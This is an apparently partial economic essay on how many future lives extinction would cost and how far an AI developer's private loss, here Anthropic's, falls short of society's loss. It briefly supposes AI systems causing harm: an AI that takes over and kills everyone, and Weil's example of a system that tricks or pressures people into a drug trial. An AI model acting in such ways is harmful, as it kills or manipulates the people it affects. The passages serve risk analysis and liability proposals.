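Bostrom (2003) made the first well-known estimate on this scale, in *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. He also estimated how many people it could support if their minds ran on computers. A computer built around a star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain might need 10^17, so the supercluster could support 10^38 digital people.

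Bostrom used those figures to calculate what humanity loses by delaying settlement, which is 10^23 potential lives for each century of delay, or 10^38 if digital minds are possible. They are often quoted as totals, but the total depends on how long the settlements last. Over a billion years, or 10 million centuries, it would be 10^30 biological lives or 10^45 digital ones.

Newberry considers a series of increasingly large settlements. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so he multiplies Earth's 11 billion people by two billion to get roughly 2 × 10^19 for the Solar System. He expects a civilisation there to last 2.5 billion years, half the Sun's remaining main-sequence lifetime. For digital minds, he assumes that 1 per cent of the available energy is used to run them and that each needs about 20 watts, the same as a human brain.

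| Where people live | F, biological lives only | F, digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| All galaxies within reach | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Newberry's biological figures for the Milky Way and beyond seem to contain a mistake. He says he multiplied the Solar System's population by the number of stars in the galaxy, which is at least 100 billion. That would give about 10^30 people, but he reports 10^25. Greaves and MacAskill and Thorstad all copied the lower figure. Newberry also says that a very sceptical reader, who gives the Solar System scenario a 1-in-10,000 chance and rules out anything larger, should expect 10^28 lives. Multiplying the stated inputs gives about 10^23. Neither error affects Newberry's argument much, but hardly anyone seems to have checked these numbers, perhaps because a factor of 100,000 makes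 so little difference to a number this large.

Greaves and MacAskill take 10^24 future lives as their main estimate, without choosing between the scenarios, and think any reasonable figure must be at least that high. A 1-in-1,000 chance of filling the Solar System would be enough to reach it. They also give a low estimate of 10^18, which would require only a one-in-a-billion chance, and a "restricted" estimate of 10^14 for readers who rule out both space settlement and digital minds.

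They ask readers whether learning that our descendants had spread across many solar systems would surprise them as much as winning the lottery. It probably wouldn't, so assigning such a future a probability of exactly zero is hard to defend. But the relevant probability is that of filling the Solar System to capacity and staying for billions of years, which is much less likely than founding a few colonies.

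### Thorstad's criticism

David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but he objects that the large totals leave out the risk of extinction in later centuries. Newberry discusses that risk but treats it as one that humanity faces only once. A single 17 per cent chance of extinction lowers F by 17 per cent, while the same risk repeated every century would lower it far more.

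Thorstad sets out the calculation in *High risk, low reward*, using a model that he credits to Ord. Let r be the risk of extinction in each century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of further centuries:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + … = (1 − r)/r

With 11 billion lives per century, F is then:

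| Risk per century | Expected further centuries | F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 55 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1.1 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 11 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 110 trillion |

Ord estimates a one in six risk of existential catastrophe over the next century. This includes permanent disempowerment, so the risk of extinction alone would be lower. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, F would be about 2,000 times smaller than in Newberry's modest case, which requires a risk of only 1 in 10,000 per century.

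If the population is constant and the risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected loss of future lives from this century's risk does not depend on the size of r. If humanity were sure to survive this century, it could expect to last 1/r centuries, including this one. The chance of losing them is r, so the expected loss is r × 1/r, or one century of lives. Doubling the risk in every century makes extinction this century twice as likely but halves the expected future that it would destroy. Thorstad argues that people who warn of a very high risk of extinction cannot also assume a very long future unless they can explain why the danger would pass.

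He makes a related objection to Bostrom's claim that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom multiplied 10^16 lives by 10^-8. But even a 10^-8 chance of humanity lasting a billion years requires the risk to stay below about two in a million in each of 10 million centuries. This seemingly tiny improvement would therefore require a degree of safety that nobody today could guarantee.

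A growing population raises the total, but growth helps much less when the risk is high. Thorstad considers populations that grow in proportion to time, to its square or to its cube. The cube would apply if settlers spread out from Earth in all directions at a constant speed, since the volume of space they occupied would grow that way. His formulas give these totals, in centuries of lives at the starting population:

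| Growth | Risk of 1 in 6 | Risk of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 999 |
| In proportion to time | 30 | 999,000 |
| Square of time | 330 | 2 billion |
| Cube of time | 5,430 | 6 trillion |

If the risk is one in six, even the fastest growth gives only about 60 trillion lives, and that requires settlers to start leaving Earth almost at once. They might also spread slowly. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad assumes that a new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone wants to leave, and that the next star is five light-years away. Settlement would then advance at 0.5 per cent of the speed of light. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so crossing it would take about 20 million years. Even with a constant extinction risk of only 1 in 1,000 per century, humanity would have practically no chance of surviving that long.

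### Whether the risk will fall

Most people who expect a long future think the risk will fall. They believe humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which we have the power to destroy ourselves but have not yet learned to control it. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the whole future at about one half. A constant risk of one in six per century would pass that level within four centuries, so he must also expect later centuries to be much safer.

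Suppose the dangerous period lasts T centuries with a risk of r in each, and the risk then drops to r₂ for good. The expected number of further centuries becomes:

[1 − (1 − r)^T] × (1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^T × (1 − r₂)/r₂

The first part is usually small. Nearly everything depends on (1 − r)^T, the chance of getting through the dangerous period, and on how safe the world is afterwards. With r at one in six, the expected number of centuries is:

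| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1 in 100 | Later risk 1 in 1,000 | Later risk 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 70 | 695 | 6,945 |
| 10 centuries | 20 | 166 | 1,619 |
| 50 centuries | 5 | 5 | 6 |

If the danger passes within two centuries and the later risk is 1 in 10,000, F is about 76 trillion, close to Newberry's modest case. If the danger lasts 5,000 years, F is hardly larger than if it never ended. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. They should do everything they can to survive if the danger will last only a weekend, but if it will last a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

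So F is large only if the risk falls soon and by a large amount. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds all of them too weak.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks that civilisation as a whole could grow more patient, prudent and united, even if individual people do not. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would lower the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. For example, if a country with 5 per cent of the world's people became part of a united world, its government would have twenty times as many people to protect, which would be a reason to invest only about twenty times more in safety.

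Another argument is that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, this could make the risk rise at first and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry people most come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, which it doesn't do now.

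Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, partly answer the objection about technology. In this version, technological development can be dangerous, but it also speeds up the invention of protective measures and makes society richer. They conclude that if any risky technology already exists, stagnation is not safe either, and the growth rate that minimises the risk is usually above zero. This is a good reason to doubt that technology always makes the future more dangerous. However, the part of the argument about wealth still assumes a planner who responds sensibly to the danger, and Leigh's lecture on extinction was largely about why governments fail to respond that way.

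Settling space would also spread the risk, since an asteroid could not hit two planets at once. But Ord puts the natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take control of Earth. Settlements many light-years apart might be safer, because a disaster would take years to travel between them, but building them would take far longer than two centuries.

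If people built a superintelligent system that did what they wanted, it might help them manage every other danger, and the time of perils could end within decades. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because he says answering it would take more space than he has, but it may be the most important one for AI. Quite plausibly, AI would either kill everyone fairly soon or make extinction much less likely, in which case a constant risk is the wrong model. But a safe system would not stop someone else from building a dangerous one unless it had a great deal of power over what people were allowed to do.

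*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply posted online, points out that Thorstad's argument works only if there is almost no chance that the risk will ever fall close to zero. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at one in six per century, but think there is a 1 per cent chance that it will immediately fall to one in a million. The expected number of further centuries is then about 10,000, not five, and nearly all of them come from the 1 per cent chance.

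Even if the reply is right about the average, Thorstad's criticism means that a large F depends on the chance that humanity will become extremely safe, rather than on the age of mammal species or the number of stars. Nobody has a good way to measure that chance, so any figure for it is a guess.

### The Doomsday Argument

Some philosophers think we can put an upper limit on F without knowing anything about the risks. They imagine numbering everyone who will ever live in order of birth. If you treat your own number as a random draw, there is a 90 per cent chance that you are not in the first tenth, so the total is probably less than ten times the number born so far. About 120 billion people have been born, which would put F below about 1.1 trillion. If F were 100 trillion, you would be among the first 0.12 per cent of people ever to live, which looks like a strange coincidence.

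Newberry replies that if more people live in total, there are more chances for you to be one of them, which on one way of reasoning exactly cancels the argument. He adds that the argument is only a starting point, which other evidence about the future can outweigh. He also argues that the average total it implies is infinite, not small, because it gives a 10 per cent chance that the total is more than ten times the births so far, a 1 per cent chance that it is more than a hundred times, and so on without end. Philosophers still disagree about the argument, and it seems too shaky to set a value for F.

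### Falling birth rates

All the estimates so far assume that people will keep having enough children, but they may not. A steady population needs about 2.1 children per woman. According to Reason, the average woman had five children in the 1960s and has 2.2 now, and demographers expect the world's population to peak at just over 10 billion this century and then shrink.

In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) estimate how many more people will be born if birth rates stay low permanently. Thorstad reports that if the world settles at 1.66 children per woman, they find that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without any risk of extinction. At 1.8 children, the number is still only about 30 billion. *Depopulation and longtermism* adds that about 120 billion people have already been born, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

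A rough calculation gives much the same answer. At 130 million births a year, about 3.9 billion people are born in a 30-year generation. With 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about 79 per cent as large as the one before, so the total number of births over all generations is 3.9 billion ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 19 billion. With 1.8 children per woman, the total is about 27 billion.

Birth rates might not stay low for centuries. Some religious groups have large families, and their descendants could eventually make up most of the population. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, that many children do not follow their parents' customs, and that the process would take centuries. Others expect birth rates to rise as technology makes it easier to bring up children, but birth rates fell even as washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working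 hours made it easier.

Karpf, reviewing a later book by Spears and Geruso, says they dismiss the possibility that future generations will want different things, which he calls "sloppy futurism". The criticism is fair if they are making a forecast. Nobody in 1700 could have predicted today's birth rates, and a projection over a thousand years would be even less reliable. But the same criticism applies equally to anyone who assumes a steady population of 11 billion for a million years.

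Low birth rates would also undermine Parfit's comparison. If a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of people and the survivors had too few children to replace themselves, the population would never recover. The catastrophe would then prevent about 99 per cent of future lives, and extinction would prevent only about 1 per cent more of them.

### Whether future lives would be good

F counts future lives regardless of how good they are. If the average future life were bad, w would be negative, and a larger F would make extinction look better.

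Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living. He argues that most people think lives today usually are worth living, and that a civilisation able to settle the stars could surely provide decent conditions. But such a civilisation might not choose to provide them. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses AI to police the population and then hands power to an AI system that shares his aims. Such a regime could last as long as civilisation itself. Digital minds might be especially vulnerable, since an owner could copy them cheaply and make them work.

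A small share of terrible lives could outweigh a large share of good ones. If 90 per cent of future lives were good, and each of the rest was ten times as bad as a good life is good, the total value would be negative. Still, people generally try to make their lives better, and today's rich countries have less hunger and early death than any earlier society. This seems a decent reason to expect the average value to be positive, though not to be certain of it.

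Counting animals makes it harder to judge whether human extinction would be a net loss. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh notes that sentient vertebrates may outnumber people by between 1,000 and 100,000 to one. Even if each counted for only a thousandth as much as a person, their total welfare would matter at least as much as ours. Human extinction would spare animals from factory farming, but it would also remove the only species that might one day reduce suffering in the wild. Which effect matters more depends on whether people would ever reduce that suffering, and there is little evidence either way.

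### Whether AI successors would replace what was lost

An AI system that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation itself, whereas an asteroid would leave no one to do so. Greaves and MacAskill point out that such a system could spread to other stars, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and that it might create a huge workforce of other AIs. If those AIs were conscious and their lives went well, extinction would prevent future human lives but not all good future lives.

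Greaves and MacAskill think this possibility deserves to be taken seriously. Leading theories of the mind allow that a computer could be conscious, and Greaves and MacAskill count any descendants with a moral status like ours as "human", whether or not they are biological. But an AI could be very capable without feeling anything. A galaxy full of machines making paperclips, as in Bostrom's example, might contain no welfare at all. If the machines did have feelings, those feelings might not be pleasant, and we would have little reason to expect an AI that had just killed eight billion people to protect anyone's welfare.

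The largest estimates of F are the most vulnerable to this problem because the lives they count are mainly digital minds. It would be inconsistent to value digital minds when estimating what humanity could achieve but ignore them when considering what would exist after an AI takeover.

Even so, the effect on F may be modest. If AI successors would achieve half of what a human future would have achieved, the loss is half as large, which hardly matters when the estimates differ by a factor of trillions. The effect would be large only if the successors' future would be about as good as ours or better. The loss of the future would then shrink to nothing or become a gain, although everyone alive today would still have died. A future that good seems unlikely to come from a system that people had failed to control, since it could have many different goals and few of them involve anyone's welfare.

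### Three values of F

No single number can represent all this. The low value below assumes that the world's birth rate falls below the level needed to keep the population steady and stays there. A constant risk of one in six would give a similar figure, 55 billion. The middle value is a tenth of Newberry's modest case, because his million-year future requires an extinction risk of only 1 in 10,000 per century. The high value is Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. It is the right value for anyone who takes averages literally and gives large-scale space settlement even a small chance, but almost all of it comes from a future that probably won't happen.

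All three estimates assume that future lives would be good on average and that AI successors would not make up for their loss. Discounting future welfare would shrink all three.

| | F | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 billion | Women have about 1.8 children on average and birth rates never recover. Nobody settles space. |
| Middle | 10 trillion | About 11 billion people live on Earth. The risk of extinction is about 1 in 1,000 per century, either from now on or after two dangerous centuries. |
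| High | 10^24 | There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that people fill the Solar System and live there for billions of years. |

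## Calculating the multiplier

Every term in M = V(N + wF)/P now has at least a rough value, so we can work out how many times larger the social cost of extinction is than the private loss. For the firm, take Anthropic at its offer-price value of $1.5 trillion, and value each life at $10 million. If future lives count for nothing:

S = $10 million × 8.3 billion = $83 quadrillion

M = $83 quadrillion ÷ $1.5 trillion ≈ 55,000

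For every dollar that Anthropic would lose, the people alive today would lose about $55,000.

### Adding future lives

Future lives add wF to the 8.3 billion in the brackets. Suppose F is 40 billion, which is between the estimates for permanently low birth rates (30 billion) and for a constant one-in-six risk of extinction each century (55 billion). If these lives count fully, extinction loses 48.3 billion lives, valued at $483 quadrillion, and M is about 320,000. The other rows use larger values of F: 10 trillion (the middle value), 10^14 (Newberry's modest case, at two different weights) and 10^24 (the high value).

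| Future lives (F) | Weight (w) | Social cost, in quadrillions of dollars | Multiplier (M) | Future's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0 | 83 | 55,000 | 0% |
| 40 billion | 1 | 483 | 320,000 | 83% |
| 10^14 | 0.01 | 10,083 | 6.7 million | 99.2% |
| 10 trillion | 1 | 100,083 | 67 million | 99.9% |
| 10^14 | 1 | 1,000,083 | 670 million | 99.99% |
| 10^24 | 1 | 10^16 | 6.7 × 10^18 | Almost 100% |

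At $1 million per life, each multiplier would be a tenth as large, and the smallest would be 5,500. For present people alone, the OECD's world figure of $2.7 million gives about 15,000, and the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million gives about 79,000.

Even Richard Posner's total of $600 trillion, which seemed far too low, gives a multiplier of 400. According to *The Black Hole Case*, he multiplied $50,000 per life by six billion people, then doubled the result as a "crude adjustment" for future generations. Doubling amounts to assuming that wF equals N, so the entire human future matters exactly as much as the people alive today.

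In the row for 10^14 lives counted fully, the deaths of everyone now alive make up less than 0.01 per cent of the loss. The multiplier of 670 million therefore comes almost entirely from counting people who do not exist yet.

### Founders and employees

Anthropic's founders each have less to lose than the company, so their multipliers are larger. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each holds about 240 million shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price. If P is between $20 billion and $200 billion, a founder's multiplier is between 415,000 and 4.2 million, counting only present people.

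Counting deaths instead of dollars gives a much larger multiplier. The founder would lose one life and the world would lose 8.3 billion, so M is 8.3 billion. If we count the founder's loss as their own life and the lives of nine people they love, M is 830 million.

The two methods differ by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000 for a single life, because the dollar method values the founder's life at $20 billion to $200 billion and everyone else's at $10 million. For an employee with a P of $10 million, both methods give a multiplier of 8.3 billion.

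Suppose a release would earn the founder $100 million and benefit nobody else. A founder with a P of $20 billion would accept a risk of up to 1 in 200. If society valued the money at face value, it would accept a risk of at most 1 in 830 million. These limits differ by a factor of 4.2 million, which is the founder's dollar multiplier.

Counting in lives instead of dollars would not change either limit. The $100 million gain is worth a two-hundredth of a life to the founder, but ten lives at the $10 million per life we use for everyone else. This 2,000-fold difference offsets the 2,000-fold difference between the two multipliers. The dollar multiplier is therefore the better guide to how far a founder's judgment about profits might differ from society's, while the count of lives gives a fairer picture of who would be harmed.

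| Who decides | Private loss (P) | M, present people only | M, with 10 trillion future lives counted fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as a company | $1.5 trillion | 55,000 | 67 million |
| A co-founder | $20 billion to $200 billion | 415,000 to 4.2 million | 500 million to 5 billion |
| A typical employee | $10 million to $100 million | 830 million to 8.3 billion | 1 trillion to 10 trillion |
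| A small outside shareholder | $10 million to $50 million | 1.7 billion to 8.3 billion | 2 trillion to 10 trillion |

A government would have a far smaller multiplier if it cared equally about all its citizens. If we count only people alive today and value every life equally, M would be about 25 for the American government, because about 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States.

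### Which input matters most

To compare the inputs, start with a V of $10 million, an F of 10 trillion, a w of 0.01 and a P of $1.5 trillion. These give a multiplier of about 720,000. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Range | Multiplier (M) | Highest M ÷ lowest M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's value (P) | $2.01 trillion to $852 billion | 540,000 to 1.3 million | 2.4 |
| Value of a life (V) | $2.7 million to $14.2 million | 195,000 to 1 million | 5 |
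| Weight on future lives (w) | 0 to 1 | 55,000 to 67 million | 1,200 |
| Future lives (F) | 30 billion to 10^24 | 57,000 to 6.7 × 10^16 | 1.2 trillion |

The values for P are Anthropic's valuation at the opening price ABC News reported for its first day of trading and OpenAI's valuation in its March funding round.

F matters far more than any other input unless w is zero, in which case F drops out and V matters most. Better studies of what people pay for safety would do little to narrow the overall range, because most of the disagreement is about how long humanity will last and whether future lives count.

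At a weight of 0.01, however, the future accounts for more than half of the social cost only if F is above 830 billion. Someone who expects birth rates to stay low and gives future people a small weight should get almost the same multiplier as someone who ignores them.

### The price of a one-in-a-million risk

Counting only people alive today, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected cost of $83 billion, as calculated earlier. If future lives count as much as present ones, the expected cost rises to $483 billion with 40 billion future lives, $100 trillion with 10 trillion, and $1 quadrillion with 10^14. If each future life has a weight of 0.01 instead, the figure for 10^14 lives is about $10 trillion.

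The same risk costs Anthropic $1.5 million. It costs a founder $20,000 to $200,000 and a typical employee $10 to $100, though people may pay proportionally more to avoid risks this small.

The multiplier also gives the largest risk that Anthropic could pay for. At a 1 in 55,000 risk of extinction, the expected cost to present people is $1.5 trillion, which is Anthropic's entire value.

Extinction Bounties is a website that advocates rewarding people for reporting dangerous AI development. Its *How large should an extinction bounty be?* estimates the expected harm from a one-in-a-million extinction risk at $82 billion, using a population of 8.2 billion. The website treats this as a lower bound because it leaves out future generations. The calculation starts from economist Robin Hanson's proposed rule that a fine should equal the expected harm divided by the chance of detection. A developer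 with a 50% chance of being caught would then owe $164 billion, more than all the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June.

Extinction Bounties argues that such fines are too large to impose, but that much smaller ones, such as $1 million per person per day, would work because people who can build advanced AI have plenty of other careers open to them. That seems right, since a deterrent only has to make the work unattractive. At $1 million each, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would owe $5.3 billion a day.

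Much earlier, physicists faced the same problem of putting a value on tiny risks. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines the claim that a particle collider was safe because it had at most a 2-in-100-million chance of destroying the Earth. With six billion people alive, that chance means up to 120 expected deaths. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent replies that no government would have approved the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad.

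Kent also compares extinction with ordinary safety rules. British guidelines for nuclear waste called for further precautions until the yearly risk of serious harm fell below one in a million, even for accidents likely to kill fewer than ten people. He argues that a consistent standard would keep the yearly risk of extinction well below 10^-15. If extinction costs $83 quadrillion, a yearly risk of 10^-15 has an expected cost of $83 a year. A one-in-a-million risk is a billion times too large by this standard.

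Kent cites a less cautious threshold. In an interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. With today's population, that chance would mean about 25,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, later suggested that Compton had made the number up.

### Weil's punitive damages

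Courts cannot award damages after extinction, but they could make developers pay for the risk beforehand. Gabriel Weil of Touro Law proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done much worse.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that tricks or pressures 100 people into joining a drug trial. Each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 participants, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

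At $10 million per life, a $1 trillion catastrophe represents 100,000 deaths. The social cost of extinction is 83,000 times as large, even without counting future lives. If the 0.2 per cent chance were a chance of extinction, the damages would be $166 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Weil's $2 billion would cover the damages for an extinction risk of only about 1 in 40 million.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* applies the idea to extinction. If deploying the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of "the value of human extinction". Weil doesn't put a dollar figure on that value, but at $83 quadrillion, the damages would be $83 billion, or $830 million for each participant if they shared it equally. He would give more to people whose injuries could be avoided by precautions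 that would also do a lot to prevent a catastrophe.

Extinction can account for most of the expected cost even when it is much less likely than a smaller disaster. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion, and the second to 8,300, or $83 billion.

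The judgment-proof problem arises sooner under the proposal than Weil's $2 billion example suggests. He says in the interview that insurance policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, so a developer could insure only about an eighth of the $83 billion. For a risk above 1 in 55,000, the damages would exceed Anthropic's whole value.

American courts might not use $10 million per life either. Weil notes that awards for deaths tend to be lower than regulators' figures, partly because tort law ignores what a life is worth to the person who loses it. Relatives can sue for their own losses, but extinction would leave no relatives. Johnson observes in *The Black Hole Case* that the legal cost of a quick extinction might therefore be zero. Lawmakers would probably have to specify a value before a court could charge a developer for the risk.

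### Published ratios

Explicit estimates of the multiplier seem scarce. The closest may be in David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models a race between two developers. Each developer loses D in a catastrophe, so the social cost is 2D and the multiplier is 2.

Tan gets such a low figure because he counts only the two racers. He has the United States and China in mind, so D could stand for the loss to an entire country, but most people live in other countries. If he included everyone alive, and each person lost as much as a racer, the multiplier would be 8.3 billion instead of 2. His model is meant to explain why developers race, and it doesn't show how large the gap is.

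Kent gives a different ratio, between future and present lives. He assumes that about 10^10 people are alive at any time, each living for 100 years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. This gives 10^17 future lives, so counting them makes the social cost of extinction ten million times as large. For Anthropic, this ratio implies a multiplier of about 670 billion.

### How much the ratio means

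A company's multiplier depends on its value, so it can change even if the danger from AI stays the same. Anthropic's multiplier for present people fell from 55,000 to about 47,000 when its shares closed above their offer price. A nearly bankrupt company worth $1 million would have a multiplier of 83 billion. A company's multiplier is undefined when losses are measured in lives, because that would mean dividing by zero lives.

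The externality, S − P, is much more stable than the multiplier. Subtracting Anthropic's $1.5 trillion from $83 quadrillion reduces the total by less than 0.002 per cent. A government setting a tax would need the externality, or its expected value at a given risk, and could ignore the multiplier.

Johnson objects more broadly that changing the inputs to calculations like these can reverse the result. Posner estimated that a particle collider would bring $2.1 billion in benefits, cost $1.7 billion to build and run, and carry an expected extinction cost of $500 million, for a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raises the benefits to $3 billion and lowers the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, figures that seem no less reasonable, and gets a net gain of $1.1 billion.

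This is a serious problem when the costs and benefits are close, as they were in Posner's example. It matters less for the claim that a developer's private loss is a tiny part of the social cost. Even if the multiplier of 55,000 were 100 times too high, the correct figure would still be 550.

The larger multipliers are less robust because F has no natural upper limit. Doubling the number of future lives roughly doubles M once those lives make up most of the loss, and an infinite future would make M infinite. Johnson shows that if extinction is an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-trillion risk of it carries an infinite expected loss. The calculation could then distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one only if the careful one had eliminated the risk entirely.

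### Fanaticism

Even a finite F can depend almost entirely on possibilities that hardly anyone believes in. The largest future in Newberry's estimates has 10^54 digital minds across every reachable galaxy. A 1-in-10^30 chance of that future would add 10^24 lives to F, as many as the entire high estimate. Nobody can distinguish a probability of 10^-30 from one of 10^-33, but using one instead of the other changes this contribution by a factor of 1,000.

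Philosophers call the willingness to follow such numbers fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* illustrates it with a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first would certainly save a person from malaria. The second researches an exotic form of matter that has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks more happy lives are always better should choose the research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

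In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) states fanaticism for both great goods and great disasters. According to fanaticism, for every bad outcome, there is a worse prospect that consists of only a tiny chance of an extreme disaster. A fanatic could therefore prefer the certain deaths of a billion people to a tiny chance of losing a sufficiently large future.

The fanaticism objection applies to tiny probabilities of enormous futures, and the probability of extinction from AI need not be tiny. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8.3 billion people is not tiny, and someone who rejects fanaticism can still take it seriously. The objection also doesn't affect the multiplier of 55,000, which doesn't count future lives.

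One response is to ignore any outcome whose probability is small enough, but it is hard to decide where to set the threshold. The high value of F comes from a 1-in-1,000 chance that people fill the Solar System. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, that chance still counts and M is 6.7 × 10^18. With a threshold of 1 in 100, it is excluded and even Newberry's modest case gives only 670 million, so raising the threshold by a factor of 100 lowers M by a factor of ten billion.

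Another response, which Wilkinson says many economists favour, is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can matter. If the whole future could never matter more than a thousand times as much as the people alive today, Anthropic's multiplier could not exceed about 55 million, however large F became. But there is no obvious place to set the ceiling. A ceiling also means that an extra good life adds less when the world has already contained many others, so the right choice today could depend on how many people lived well in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds this much harder to believe than fanaticism.

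He also defends fanaticism with a series of small trades. Most people would give up saving one person for certain in exchange for a 99 per cent chance of saving vastly more. They are then offered another trade, which multiplies the chance by 0.99 again and enormously increases the number saved. Each trade looks good, but after about 2,300 of them the chance of saving anyone is less than one in ten billion. To avoid fanaticism, you have to refuse one of these trades, and it is hard to say which.

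Wilkinson adds that our instincts about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, agrees that the instinct against fanaticism is appealing but argues that we cannot satisfy it in every case.

These are good reasons to doubt that any simple rule will remove the problem, but the largest multipliers are still not useful. A developer could reason just as fanatically that releasing a model slightly sooner has a one-in-10^30 chance of securing those 10^54 lives. The decision would then depend on which of two unmeasurable probabilities was larger, and the deaths of 8.3 billion people would hardly affect it.

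## Whether the gap leads developers to take excessive risks

If Anthropic counts only its own market value, extinction would cost the people alive today 55,000 times as much as it would cost the company. This gap seems to give developers a strong reason to be reckless, though they would also die, and some people think that is reason enough for them to be careful.

### The objection that developers share the risk

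In *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for philanthropists from the charity Founders Pledge, Barnes (2024) argues that AI companies will collect the profits while society bears the costs. He compares them to chemical companies that pollute rivers.

Matthew Barnett disputed this in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He doubts that rational, well-informed developers have any incentive to race, because existential risk falls on them as well as on everyone else. He thinks the main danger is that nobody can easily predict what AI will do once it is in wide use, which he calls a "knowledge problem". Developers might then act unwisely out of ignorance. If they cannot foresee the harm, research into AI's likely effects makes more sense than a tax on AI development, which would suit a situation where developers ignore harm to others.

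Barnett gave a fuller version in May 2025, in a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, a post arguing that humanity could choose not to build artificial general intelligence. He added that the benefits are widely shared too, since higher incomes and medical breakthroughs would reach far more people than the winning lab's staff. He concluded that each lab's private calculation already contains "a big slice of the social calculus". In his view, if the labs seem to be racing, they must disagree about facts, such as how quickly the risk rises as AI becomes more capable.

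Anthropic's $1.5 trillion is about 0.002 per cent of the $83 quadrillion that present people would lose, so "a big slice" is wrong as a description of the losses. But Barnett is right to consider the benefits too, because a developer that bears a tiny share of the losses has no reason to take excessive risks if its share of the gains is equally tiny.

### Shares of the gains and losses

Suppose a release would bring the world a total gain G if it went well and a total loss L if it caused extinction, which has probability p. Society should accept the release if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, which means:

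p / (1 − p) < G / L

The left-hand side is the odds of disaster. A developer that receives a share s of the gains and bears a share b of the losses will accept the release if:

p / (1 − p) < (s / b) × (G / L)

The developer therefore accepts odds s/b times as high as society would. If s is 2 per cent and b is 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 200, so if society would accept odds of 1 to 10,000, the developer would accept odds of 1 to 50, a probability of about 2 per cent. If s equals b, the developer makes the same choice as a benevolent planner, even if both shares are a billionth.

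The share b is 1 divided by the multiplier M, so for Anthropic it is 1 in 55,000. If the company kept 2 per cent of the value it created, it would accept odds of extinction 1,100 times too high. A founder owns about 1.3 per cent of Anthropic, and so gets a much smaller share of the gains than the company, but also has less to lose. For small risks, a founder would accept odds between 110 and 1,100 times too high.

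The 2 per cent is only an assumption, but a much lower figure would not change the conclusion. The ratio would fall to 1 only if Anthropic kept no more than a 55,000th of the value it creates. For that to be true, even if only a tenth of its $33.2 billion revenue from the first nine months of 2026 were profit, the world would have to have gained about $180 trillion from its models in that time, or one and a half years of world output.

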